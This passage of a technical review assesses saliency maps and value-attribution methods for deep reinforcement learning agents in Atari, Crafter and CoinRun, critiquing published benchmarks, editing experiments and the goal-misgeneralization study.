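They also correlated the change in reward with the change in saliency. The correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.27 for object maps, from −0.10 to −0.02 for blur maps, and from 0.26 to 0.29 for the three changes reported for Jacobian maps. Even the largest accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variance. The paper describes the object-map correlations as insignificant for all but one change, but its table shows three of the four with p-values below 0.001. Those p-values overstate the evidence because successive steps of an averaged run are not independent. They set saliency to zero once an agent had died, which can create a correlation by itself.

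Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency does not determine behaviour, because the agent played very differently even when the maps were similar. This is correct, but the experiment also partly supports the map, which marked the score as important, because changing only the score changed how the agent played. The map could not show how the agent used the score. The agent may also have played worse partly because some displays, such as a score of 3,000 at the start, looked unlike anything in training.

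This case study gives no separate saliency for the critic, and the rewards depend on the actor's choices. The survey includes a claim, from a paper by Mott and colleagues, that the score is an important factor in computing the value function. A critic could use the score display as a proxy for progress, as in Enduro. To test the claim, a researcher could set the display to 0 late in a game and read V̂ before the agent moves. If V̂ rose, that would show that the display affects the estimate. It would not show that the new estimate was wrong, since an agent that reads the score may also play differently after the change.

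### Enemy distance in Amidar

Enemies near the player seemed more salient than distant ones, which suggested that the agent had learned to identify and avoid nearby enemies. Atrey and colleagues first recorded distance and saliency over 1,000 frames of ordinary play. They then moved salient enemies closer to the player or farther away and measured saliency again. The table gives the correlation between distance and saliency. A negative number means nearer enemies were more salient, as the hypothesis predicts.

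| Enemy | Object map, ordinary play | Object map, enemy moved | Blur map, ordinary play | Blur map, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

The −0.298 for enemy 2 is probably a misprint for −0.030, which would fit the p-value of 0.35 printed beside it.

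Atrey and colleagues say that distance and saliency are uncorrelated, and they use this case to warn that people see patterns where none exist. Their claim is nearly right for object maps, where enemy 4 is the only exception. It is too strong for blur maps, where all five correlations in ordinary play are negative. These correlations are weak, accounting for 4 to 10 per cent of the variance, but they match the pattern the researchers thought they saw. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlation disappeared for every enemy except the first, so distance was mostly a correlate of blur saliency rather than a cause. Something else that varies during play, such as where on the board the encounter happens, may affect both.

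The way enemies move in Amidar complicates the interpretation. Tosch and colleagues concluded from watching the game that enemies follow fixed loops, probably read from a table indexed by time. If someone moves an enemy next to the player, it jumps back to its scheduled place at the next step, so it poses little danger. If the edited games kept this rule, a network would have been right to ignore the displaced enemy. Tosch and colleagues also disabled the jump button of an agent trained with scheduled enemies and found that it died quickly against enemies that moved by other rules. They suggest that it had memorized the enemies' paths instead of learning to avoid enemies.

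Here too, there are no separate figures for the critic and the actor, and the blur and Jacobian maps don't show the sign of the effect. Computing V̂ with the enemy close and subtracting V̂ with the enemy far away would show whether a nearby enemy lowers the estimate, and by how much.

### Measuring the value of a tunnel

The same kind of subtraction would decide between the two explanations of the Breakout result. Let T(c) be a board with a tunnel in column c. Let U(c) be a board with the same number of bricks missing from each row, but scattered so that they form no tunnel. The two boards have the same points left to win, and the ball and paddle are in the same places. If the network takes in several recent frames, the experimenter has to redraw all of them, or the wall will seem to change in mid-flight. The critic's estimate of what the tunnel adds is

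D̂(c) = V̂(T(c)) − V̂(U(c))

Suppose D̂ is 0.5 for a tunnel on either side, V̂ is 3.0 on both tunnel boards, and a blur lowers V̂ to 2.4 on the left but only to 2.9 on the right. The blur scores are then 0.18 and 0.005, so the map is misleading because it makes the left tunnel look 36 times as salient although the critic values the two equally. If D̂ is instead 0.5 on the left and 0 on the right, the map is broadly accurate and the critic has not learned a position-independent concept of a tunnel.

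To check whether such a critic is wrong, the experimenter has to let the agent play on from each board many times and average the returns, using the same rewards and discount factor as in training. If the left tunnel raises the average return by 0.5 and the right tunnel does not raise it, the critic has correctly estimated the value for an agent that benefits only from the left tunnel. If both tunnels raise the average return by 0.5, the critic underestimates the value of the right tunnel.

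Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) had already made this comparison between estimate and return, though not for tunnels, in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a dueling Q-network on an editable version of Amidar and subtracted the agent's actual return from the network's value estimate. In ordinary games the errors were small and roughly balanced around zero, but in edited games the network always overestimated. The errors were worst when the researchers had filled in one to four of the 88 track segments or moved the player's starting point. In those games the agent often stood still and died without completing a segment, while the network kept predicting rewards. The games were still playable, since agents trained on them reached 77 and 90 per cent of the normal reward. A critic's value estimate that hardly changes after an edit may therefore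 fail to reflect that its own policy no longer works.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Beylier and colleagues agree with critics of saliency maps that a saliency profile alone is not enough to establish that a policy uses a feature, so they paired their maps with the recoloured bricks described earlier. They used the same test frames throughout training, so any change in the profile had to come from the network's weights.

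*A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) addresses the lack of a known right answer to check a saliency map against. It rebuilds the Atari console as a program that supplies gradients and exactly matches the memory and screen of a reference emulator in all 64 supported games. Researchers can therefore check an attribution from the joystick to the screen against a fully known mechanism. But the console is not a trained network, and an attribution method that works on it may still fail on a critic.

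The most direct recent test of a critic doesn't use saliency maps. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) edited states of Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, and compared the critic's value estimate, V̂, before and after. The agent earns 1 point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, and it can mine a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe. They took 3,483 states from just before the agent mined its first diamond and made four versions of each, containing both the diamond and the pickaxe, only the diamond, only the pickaxe, or neither. For 95.6 per cent of the states, V̂ was highest in the version with both. In another test, V̂ was higher with a ripe plant, which the agent can eat, than with an unripe one in 99.3 per cent of 1,883 states.

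Naderi and colleagues conclude that the critic has learned when a diamond can be collected. Their criterion is weaker than that. A critic that simply added 0.5 for a diamond and 0.3 for a pickaxe would give 0.8 with both, 0.5 or 0.3 with one, and 0 with neither, and would pass every time. The quantity that tests for the rule is

V̂(both) − V̂(diamond only) − V̂(pickaxe only) + V̂(neither)

which is zero for the adding critic and positive for one that values the diamond more when it has the tool. The expected orderings also come from the researchers' knowledge of the game, without returns from continued play, and all the results concern one training run.

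Naderi and colleagues' inventory test is stronger evidence that a feature drives the value estimate. In each of 10,000 episodes, they swapped the agent's inventory between an early and a late moment and changed nothing else in either state. The late inventory lowered V̂ at both moments in 89 per cent of the episodes. The agent has no memory, and its inventory is a good sign of how many achievements it has already used up, so the critic relies on the inventory as a measure of progress, like the timer critic in the running game. Giving an early agent better tools does not use up any achievements, so the lower estimate may well be wrong for the edited state. They did not test this by continuing play from the edited states.

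## Separating state value from action value in Q-network saliency

The Crafter tests take V̂ directly from a critic, but an ordinary Q-network outputs only action values, which combine how good the state is with how the actions compare. A feature can therefore be salient for a Q-value because it affects the agent's prospects, the agent's choice of action, or both.

Suppose an agent can move left or right, and its network estimates the values of these actions at 5 and 4, so it moves left. Hiding one part of the screen changes the estimates to 3 and 2. Both estimates fall by 2, but left is still better by 1. Hiding a different part instead changes the estimates to 4 and 5. Their mean is still 4.5, but the agent would now move right.

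If the agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, that Q-value is also its estimate of the state's value. The first change lowers this estimate from 5 to 3, and the second leaves it at 5. Tracking only the Q-value of the original action, left, would show a fall of 2 in the first case and 1 in the second, although the second fall comes entirely from the change in ranking.

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compares five saliency methods on the state value and on what it calls the action-value, which it measures by the advantage.

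### Five ways to perturb a frame

All five methods change the frame and record what happens to the Q-values:

- Occlusion Sensitivity slides a small square of one colour, such as black, across the frame. The pixels under it score highly if the chosen action's Q-value falls.
- Noise Sensitivity is the blur saliency of Greydanus and colleagues, with Q-values in place of the actor's logits.
- RISE dims many regions at once with random masks.
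- LIME divides the frame into patches of similar neighbouring pixels and blacks out different combinations of them. It then fits a simple model that predicts the Q-value from which patches are visible, and the model's weights are the scores.
- SARFA works with any way of hiding pixels, and the main comparison used black circles. Its distinctive part is the scoring formula.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, define a pixel's importance as the average output over random masks that leave the pixel visible. With N masks Mᵢ, each made from a coarse grid whose cells stay visible with probability p, the estimate for pixel λ is

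S(λ) = (1/pN) Σᵢ Q̂(I ⊙ Mᵢ, â) Mᵢ(λ)

where I is the frame and â is the action that the agent chose in the full frame. Smoothing the grid up to the size of the frame avoids sharp edges that the network might react to.

### Why SARFA gives a change of level zero

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, designed SARFA to explain a chosen action â. It first turns the Q-values into proportions with a softmax and measures how much the chosen action's share falls when the state s becomes the perturbed state s′:

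P(s,â) = exp Q̂(s,â) / Σₐ exp Q̂(s,a)

Δp = P(s,â) − P(s′,â)

A second term checks whether the perturbation rearranged the other actions. SARFA applies a softmax to those actions alone, before and after the change, and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence D between the two distributions, which is zero when they are identical. The final score is the harmonic mean of Δp and K:

K = 1/(1 + D)

S = 2KΔp/(K + Δp)

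The softmax cancels a shift common to all actions, as it did for the actor's logits. The change from (5, 4) to (3, 2) is such a shift, so Δp and S are both 0. The change from (5, 4) to (4, 5) lowers the chosen action's share from 0.73 to 0.27. Only one other action remains, so D is 0, K is 1 and S is 0.63.

| Score | (5, 4) to (3, 2) | (5, 4) to (4, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the highest Q-value | 2 | 0 |
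| Fall in the chosen action's Q-value (Occlusion Sensitivity) | 2 | 1 |
| Half the squared changes in all Q-values (Noise Sensitivity) | 4 | 1 |
| SARFA | 0 | 0.63 |

Only the first row isolates the value of the state. In a real game the second row may come close, because the state's value is usually much larger than the differences between the values of its actions, as in the Seaquest network of Wang and colleagues.

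Puri and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chess position in which the engine Stockfish traps Black's rook and queen with a bishop move. White's queen plays no part in the tactic, but removing it lowers the value of every move, so the older methods mark it as salient. Puri and colleagues count this as an error, which it is in an explanation of the move, but the queen should be among the most salient pieces in an explanation of the value estimate.

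In their user study, forty club-level players had to find the right move in chess puzzles. They solved 72 per cent with SARFA maps and 57 per cent with no map, but only 41 per cent with maps scored by Greydanus and colleagues' method and 25 per cent with maps of the fall in the chosen move's Q-value. A map that highlights everything affecting the evaluation may well distract someone who is looking for one move.

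SARFA scores also depend on the scale of the rewards. If the values of two actions differ by only 0.04, as in that Seaquest network, a perturbation that swaps them changes the decision just as (4, 5) does, but it scores about 0.04 instead of 0.63. This has little effect on the ranking of pixels within one frame, but it makes SARFA scores hard to compare across games.

### Randomizing the weights

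An explanation of a trained network should change when the network loses what it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the network's weights with random ones, one layer at a time from output to input, and compared the saliency map at each stage with the original. Plain gradient maps changed considerably. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during backpropagation, hardly changed even when all the weights were random. These maps looked convincing because they resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no network.

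Huber and colleagues ran the test on four deep Q-networks (DQNs), one each for Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, using 1,000 states per game. They measured similarity by the rank order of the pixels, by local structure, and by the pattern of edges. Most of the methods passed. LIME's maps kept similar edges throughout, probably because LIME divides a given frame into the same patches whatever the weights are.

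Noise Sensitivity was the exception, since its maps changed little when the output layer was randomized. The problem was its scoring formula. Huber and colleagues first replaced the blur with black circles, which made almost no difference. When they kept the blur but scored only the chosen action's Q-value, the maps became much more dependent on the weights.

The algebra of the output layer suggests why. As in the actor-critic network, blurring changes each output by the dot product of that output's weights with Δh, the blur's effect on the last hidden layer. If the m actions have independent random weights with mean zero and variance σ², the expected Noise Sensitivity score is ½mσ²‖Δh‖². The map then mostly shows where blurring disturbs the hidden layer, whatever the output weights are. Because it barely depends on the weights that turn the hidden layer into a level and a ranking, it cannot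 separate the two.

Passing the randomization test proves little, because a method that drew a new random map every time would pass easily. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) makes this point about noisy explanations. It also shows that randomizing the upper layers leaves some statistics of the activations nearly unchanged, so a clean and accurate map should stay somewhat similar to the original. Huber and colleagues therefore use the test only to identify methods that do not work at all.

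### Inserting pixels in order of saliency

Huber and colleagues compared the methods that do work by adapting a test from Petsiuk and colleagues, which has two forms. The deletion test removes pixels from an image, starting with the most salient, and the classifier's confidence should fall quickly if the saliency map is good. The insertion test starts from an image without its details and restores pixels in the same order, so confidence should rise quickly. The score for each test is the area under the confidence curve, and a good map has a low score for deletion and a high score for insertion.

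Huber and colleagues used only insertion because they considered deletion too similar to the way perturbation methods make their maps. They started from a black frame or one of random noise and restored 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2 per cent of the frame. At each step they recorded the advantage of the action the agent had originally chosen, and that action's Q-value divided by its Q-value in the full frame. They used this ratio to represent the state value.

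The table gives the average area under the curve when the test started from black. The LIME column shows the best of three versions, and the last column comes from maps of random numbers.

| Game and output | Occlusion | Noise | SARFA | RISE | LIME | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, Q-value | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 2.83 | 0.53 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, advantage | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
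| Breakout, Q-value | 3.16 | 3.04 | 1.97 | 3.39 | 7.48 | 2.13 |
| Breakout, advantage | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Frostbite, Q-value | 5.65 | 0.58 | 1.53 | 2.40 | 5.12 | 0.51 |
| Frostbite, advantage | 0.59 | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Space Invaders, Q-value | 1.01 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Space Invaders, advantage | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

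Huber and colleagues conclude that SARFA is best for the action-value, while Occlusion Sensitivity and RISE are better suited to the state value. Their conclusion about SARFA is well supported for black starts, where it did best on the advantage in every game but Breakout. Its low scores on the Q-value also fit the formula. None of the SARFA maps they examined highlighted the displayed score, while maps from the other methods regularly did. The score can be a proxy for progress, as in Enduro, without favouring any action.

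The second half is less well supported. LIME beat Occlusion Sensitivity on the Q-value in two of the four games, and the evidence for RISE comes mainly from the tests that started from noise. In those tests, RISE had the highest Q-value result of the original methods in three games, but in Frostbite its 0.92 was barely above the random map's 0.88.

The ranking also depends on how Huber and colleagues tuned the methods. They chose each method's settings to do well on the insertion test itself, using ten states from the same play as the final evaluation, and excluded settings that took more than three seconds per map. Occlusion Sensitivity with single-pixel squares had a combined tuning score of 6.76 but took 11 seconds, so the comparison used two-by-two-pixel squares, which scored 2.33. The benchmark therefore ranks fast versions of the methods, and it uses one trained agent per game.

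The description of SARFA in Huber and colleagues' appendix defines K as the divergence D instead of 1/(1 + D). That would reverse the term's purpose and give the change to (4, 5) a score of zero. It is probably an error in the text, since SARFA did so well on the advantage.

### Areas above 1

The Q-value curve always ends at 1, because its last point is the full frame's Q-value divided by itself. The sizes of the reported areas suggest that the horizontal axis also runs from 0 to 1. An area of 5.65 would then mean that partly restored Frostbite frames had, on average, more than five times the Q-value of the full frame, and that the test treated this large overshoot as success.

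The estimate can legitimately rise above its full-frame value while features are being restored. Suppose the estimate is 2 for an empty screen, a target adds 3, a threat subtracts 2, and a decoration adds nothing, so the estimate for the full frame is 3. Restoring the target, then the threat, then the decoration gives 2, 5, 3, 3, with an average of 3.25. Restoring the decoration before the threat gives 2, 5, 5, 3, with an average of 3.75. The second order scores better even though it ranks a feature with no effect on the estimate above one with a strong effect.

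Classifiers largely avoid this difficulty, since a good explanation of the label "dog" should identify what raises the probability of "dog". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) limit their analysis in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* to outputs of this kind, and note that for other regression outputs one would have to decide which changes count in an explanation's favour. A value estimate is a regression output, and a threat that lowers it belongs in the explanation as much as a target that raises it.

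A better test for value estimates would measure the curve's distance from the final estimate instead of its height. In the example, the first order gives distances of 1, 2, 0, 0 and the second gives 1, 2, 2, 0, so the first order, which restores the threat earlier, now scores better. The height-based test also disadvantages Noise Sensitivity, because its squared scores place both threats and targets near the top of the order. This may partly explain why Noise Sensitivity scored only a little above random maps in three of the four games.

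### Whether insertion escapes the choice of perturbation

Huber and colleagues warn that each map shows only how sensitive the agent is to the particular perturbation that produced it. Their own follow-up demonstrates this. They replaced the black squares in Occlusion Sensitivity with grey ones and repeated the tests on the Q-value:

| Game and starting frame | Black squares | Grey squares | Random map |
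|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, black | 3.08 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, noise | 0.54 | 2.98 | 0.85 |
| Frostbite, black | 5.65 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Frostbite, noise | 0.56 | 3.54 | 0.88 |

With the same agent, states and scoring formula, changing one colour moved the method from the best result in the table to slightly below a random map, or the other way round. Grey may suit the noise test because uniform noise averages to grey over a small area. SARFA behaved similarly when blurred circles replaced black ones. In Ms. Pac-Man, its advantage score fell from 1.70 to 0.23 when the test started from black and rose from −0.74 to 1.12 when it started from noise.

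The objection that Huber and colleagues raise against deletion also applies to their insertion test, because insertion has to hide the pixels it has not yet restored. A map made with black squares does well when the test also hides pixels with black. Using two starting frames, one black and one of random noise, reveals this dependence but doesn't show which result to trust. Black is the more natural choice in many Atari games, because the background is mostly black and a blacked-out enemy resembles an absent one, whereas random noise resembles nothing in the game.

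Research on image classifiers had already given reasons for caution about deletion and insertion tests. Petsiuk and colleagues observed that restoring an oval region on a plain canvas may make a classifier predict "balloon", so they started their insertion tests from a blurred image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) found that the best-ranked method in a deletion test changed when they replaced pixels with random colours instead of the average colour. Rankings also varied from image to image. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, never exceeded 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance, and values below 0.65 often count as unreliable.

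*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion to insertion, unlike Huber and colleagues, because deletion starts near the real image and insertion starts far from it. It also finds that insertion favours spread-out maps, which it says is why RISE does well on that metric. RISE's results for the state value may therefore be partly due to how spread out its maps are. Editing the game state, as Atrey and colleagues did, avoids having to choose a replacement colour but requires an editable game.

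### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

A search found no newer benchmark that repeats the separate measurement of state value and advantage. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still cites Huber and colleagues' randomization results. Beylier and colleagues repeated their key findings with two gradient methods and a perturbation method, which makes it less likely that the findings are peculiar to one kind of map. The methods could still share an error, so their agreement does not show that any of them is accurate.

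Shanklin and colleagues prove that three common criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Sufficiency, which is much like insertion, tests whether the output is preserved when only the selected features are kept. Comprehensiveness, which is much like deletion, tests whether the output falls when those features are removed. In the key-and-door critic from the first section, either key alone keeps the estimate at 1, so removing just one changes nothing. "The first key" is therefore a good explanation by sufficiency and a poor one by comprehensiveness, although both criteria describe the critic correctly.

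Maier and colleagues tested gradients on their differentiable Atari console using Space Invaders. Pushing the joystick right moves the cannon, but the console stores the cannon's position as a whole number, so the ordinary gradient from joystick to screen is zero. A smoothed gradient was nonzero only on the cannon. They have not yet used the console to rank attribution methods.

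## Tracing the value function to objects in CoinRun

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) attributed the value estimate to a hidden layer whose channels respond to objects such as coins and enemies. A saliency map attributes the estimate to pixels, so a person still has to decide which object a bright patch represents and whether the network distinguishes that object at all. The researchers also recorded whether each contribution raised or lowered the estimate, and tested part of their account by editing the network's weights.

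### The game and its value function

CoinRun is a platform game seen from the side. The agent runs and jumps past lava, buzzsaws and moving enemies to reach a coin at the end of the level. A program generates a new layout for each level, and the only reward is a fixed bonus for the coin.

Hilton and colleagues trained a convolutional actor-critic network on this game for about two billion steps. The network receives one 64 × 64 colour image at a time and has no memory. Two shaded squares in the corner of the image show the agent's velocity, which the network could not otherwise infer from a single frame. The last layer has ten outputs, one for the value estimate and nine for the actor's logits. The actor and critic share all the earlier layers.

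If the bonus counts as 1, the return is γᵀ when the agent reaches the coin after T steps and 0 when it never does. The state value is therefore the chance of finishing the level, discounted for time:

V(s) = E[γᵀ · 1(the agent reaches the coin)], with γ = 0.999

A coin that the agent is certain to reach in 100 steps is worth 0.90. A coin 50 steps away is worth the same if the agent has a 95 per cent chance of reaching it. With so little discounting, a sudden change in V̂ mostly reflects a change in the predicted chance of success.

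### Contributions that add up to the value estimate

The critic computes V̂(x) = F(A(x)), where x is the image, A(x) is the activations of the chosen layer and F is the rest of the network. Hilton and colleagues chose the third of the five convolutional layers, which has 32 channels, because they found the features in the other layers much harder to interpret.

Multiplying each activation by the gradient of F would give a simple attribution, but that gradient describes only the current activations and may have been different when they were smaller. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced for a network's inputs, average the gradient along a straight line from a baseline. Hilton and colleagues used a baseline of zero activation throughout the layer:

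C(x) = A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα

This gives one contribution for each channel at each position on the screen. To see what the contributions add up to, let g(α) = F(αA(x)). By the chain rule, g′(α) is the sum of the entries of A(x) ⊙ ∇F(αA(x)), so integrating from 0 to 1 gives

Σᵢ Cᵢ(x) = g(1) − g(0) = V̂(x) − F(0)

For instance, if V̂ is 0.95 and F(0) is 0.90, a coin might contribute +0.08 and an enemy −0.03. Hilton and colleagues found that F(0) was of the same order as the average value estimate. But zero activation need not correspond to any frame of the game, so the baseline does not represent an empty level.

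They evaluated the gradient at only ten points, α = 0.1, 0.2, …, 1, so the sum is approximate. For F(a) = a² at a = 1, these points give a contribution of 1.1 instead of the exact value of 1.

The same total can be divided among the detectors in different ways. Suppose c is 1 when the layer detects a coin, w is 1 when it detects a wall, and the value estimate rises by 0.02 only when both are present, so that F = 0.02cw. The straight line gives each detector 0.01. A path that raises c first and w second gives the coin 0 and the wall 0.02, for the same total. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that the contributions sum correctly for any path. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, cite earlier counterexamples to the original claims that integrated gradients are the only method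 with certain desirable properties. They give longer lists of requirements that only the straight line satisfies, but these justify choosing it only if the reader accepts the requirements.

### From channels to objects

Thirty-two contributions at every position are too many to display. Hilton and colleagues reduced them with non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table as the product WH of two smaller tables with no negative entries. They calculated the contributions for a few thousand frames and built a table with a column for each channel and a row for each position in each frame. Since the method can't handle negative numbers, they put the sizes of the negative contributions in separate rows. Each row of H is a direction, a weighted combination of channels, and W gives the strength of each direction at each position. Most directions were close to a single channel.

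The researchers named each direction by looking at the image patches that activated it most strongly. In one example with four directions, the labels were buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or enemies moving right. Their interface draws each direction in its own colour over the game, with positive contributions to V̂ in one panel and negative contributions in another.

The labels are simplifications. For example, a direction that responded strongly to coins also responded to the velocity square when the agent was moving right at full speed. The patches show where a direction is most active, so they may leave out much of what it does at lower activations.

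Contributions usually had the expected sign, positive for coins and negative for enemies. In one frame, ten pairs of channel and position accounted for over 80 per cent of the total absolute contribution. Some signs were surprising, such as when the buzzsaw direction contributed positively at one position and negatively right beside it. Hilton and colleagues suspect that correlations in the levels are responsible. Every level ends with a coin and a long wall. If V̂ should rise by 2 percentage points there, the network can add 1 for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Training hardly favours either solution, just as it could not separate position from the timer in the running game. An attribution can correctly reflect the network's weights in both cases, but a contribution of +3 from the coin would not mean that the coin improves the agent's chances by 3 points.

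### Diagnosing mistakes

The trained agent failed about 1 level in 200. Hilton and colleagues stepped through some of the failures and could usually explain them. In one, a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in the air, and by the time the buzzsaw reappeared, the agent could no longer avoid it. In another, the platform where the agent was about to land had moved below the edge of the screen. An agent without memory cannot account for something that has left the image. The researchers selected these examples by hand, so the examples don't show how often the interface gives a good explanation.

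They looked for errors in the value estimate by searching for steps with an unusually high or low generalized advantage estimate, a weighted sum of the current and later temporal-difference errors rₜ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ). A brief jump in V̂ produces a large temporal-difference error even when nothing happens in the game.

This search found two misidentified objects. In the first, V̂ rose from 95 to 98 per cent for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, activated the coin direction. In the second, V̂ fell from 94 to 85 per cent because the agent itself, grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background, activated the buzzsaw direction. A real buzzsaw on the screen contributed less to the fall. Neither error lasted long enough to affect how the agent played.

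These explanations apply only to the critic's estimate, and they depend on whether the attribution kept its sign. Repainting the patch and recomputing V̂ would have tested the first explanation directly.

### Blinding the agent by editing weights

Hilton and colleagues did test whether the directions were what their labels claimed. To remove a direction v, they built the projection matrix

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

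and multiplied the weights of the next layer by it. The edited network behaves as if the layer's activations had no component along v. Because v was usually close to a single channel, this is nearly the same as disconnecting that channel. They removed the buzzsaw direction from one copy of the network and the direction for enemies moving left from another, then ran each copy on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agent failed, by what it hit.

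| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with buzzsaws invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The edits were well targeted. Removing the buzzsaw direction made fatal collisions with buzzsaws 34 times as common without increasing any other kind of failure. Removing the other direction made failures from enemies moving left 29 times as common. Failures from enemies moving right also rose, from 12 levels to 97, probably because enemies can turn around.

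The last row shows that the edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. It raised buzzsaw failures only 39 per cent as much as making the buzzsaws invisible did. Repeating the procedure did not raise this figure beyond about 50 per cent without harming the agent's other abilities, so the network must also detect buzzsaws in ways that the labelled direction does not capture.

Both edits changed the value function and the policy, since the two share every layer before the last. But the experiment tested only the policy, because the table reports collisions, which depend on the actor's moves. Hilton and colleagues had found the directions by attributing V̂, so the result shows that features with large contributions to the critic's estimate also guide the actor, but not how much the value estimate depends on them.

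To test the critic, they could have run the original and edited networks on the same frames with a buzzsaw ahead and compared V̂. This would also have checked the size of the contributions, which need not equal the effect of removing a feature. In the example F = 0.02cw, the coin's contribution is 0.01, but removing the coin lowers the estimate by 0.02. The edited critic might also have been badly wrong. If its estimate no longer fell near a buzzsaw, it would have stayed high where the edited agent had become more likely to die.

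### The number of training levels

The layout of objects in CoinRun varies from level to level, and the features Hilton and colleagues found in the network corresponded to objects. This led them to the *diversity hypothesis* that a network will usually have features people can understand at a given level, such as that of objects, if and only if its training data are varied enough at that level. To test it, they repeated the analysis on an agent trained on a fixed set of 100 levels. Its value estimate rose smoothly through each level, and the directions picked out irrelevant background objects. They concluded that the network had probably memorized how many steps remained in each level, which would make it a real counterpart of the timer critic.

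They then trained networks on seven different numbers of levels, two networks for each number. Two researchers independently judged each network's directions by whether they consistently picked out the same objects and whether their contributions to V̂ made sense. The table shows averages of the published figures.

| Training levels | New levels completed (%) | Features judged interpretable (%) |
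|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63 | 20 |
| 300 | 67 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 74 | 14 |
| 3,000 | 90 | 35 |
| 10,000 | 97 | 68 |
| 30,000 | 99 | 85 |
| 100,000 | 99 | 84 |

All the networks completed more than 99 per cent of their training levels, so the difference in what they had learned showed only on new levels. Networks that completed more of the new levels generally had a larger share of features judged interpretable. Hilton and colleagues take this as support for the diversity hypothesis.

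The researchers still call the hypothesis highly unproven, and their ratings are noisy. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5 per cent of the features interpretable and the other judged 8.75 per cent. They could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on from how smoothly V̂ rose, and they stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear. A more basic problem is that they marked features down when background objects contributed to V̂. If a critic has memorized its levels from their backgrounds, attributing value to the background is correct. The ratings therefore measure how closely the network's features match human expectations, and a low rating is not evidence that the attribution method failed.

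Garcin and colleagues give a reason to expect this kind of memorization in a critic. When they trained the actor and critic as separate networks on Procgen, the critic's activations carried 324 per cent more information about which moments of play follow each other than a shared network's did, while the actor's carried almost none. A critic whose activations identify the level and the moment can predict the time left without detecting a coin.

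### Moving the coin

CoinRun's layouts varied, but the coin was always at the end of the level, beside a wall. The diversity hypothesis therefore predicts that the network might not represent the coin separately from its surroundings. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues tested whether it did by moving the coin.

Researchers trained actor-critic agents on 100,000 levels with the coin in its usual place, then tested them with the coin at a random reachable position. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that the agent remains capable in the new environment but pursues something other than what it was rewarded for.

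Some agents collect the coin only because it lies in their way. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50 per cent, and suggests that the difference may come from the trained agent's skill at staying alive. An agent that gets the coin in nearly 60 per cent of levels may therefore not be seeking it at all.

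Langosco and colleagues also measured V̂, because the agent's behaviour alone doesn't show what the critic learned. They used 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The average estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage.

This comparison can distinguish between critics that the attribution cannot. Suppose one critic adds 0.01 for a coin and 0.01 for an end wall, while another adds 0.02 only when both are present. Integrated gradients credit the coin with 0.01 in both. Removing the coin from the end of a level lowers the first critic's estimate by 0.01 and the second's by 0.02, but doesn't change the estimate of a third critic that responds only to the wall. The measurements fit the third critic best, although an average could hide effects that vary between images, and a small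 effect could have gone undetected.

Gradient maps of V̂ were less decisive. The end wall was at least as prominent as the coin, but the signs of the gradients were often hard to interpret, and buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise the value estimate. Langosco and colleagues concluded from the maps only that the wall seemed more important than the coin and that the coin might still matter somewhat.

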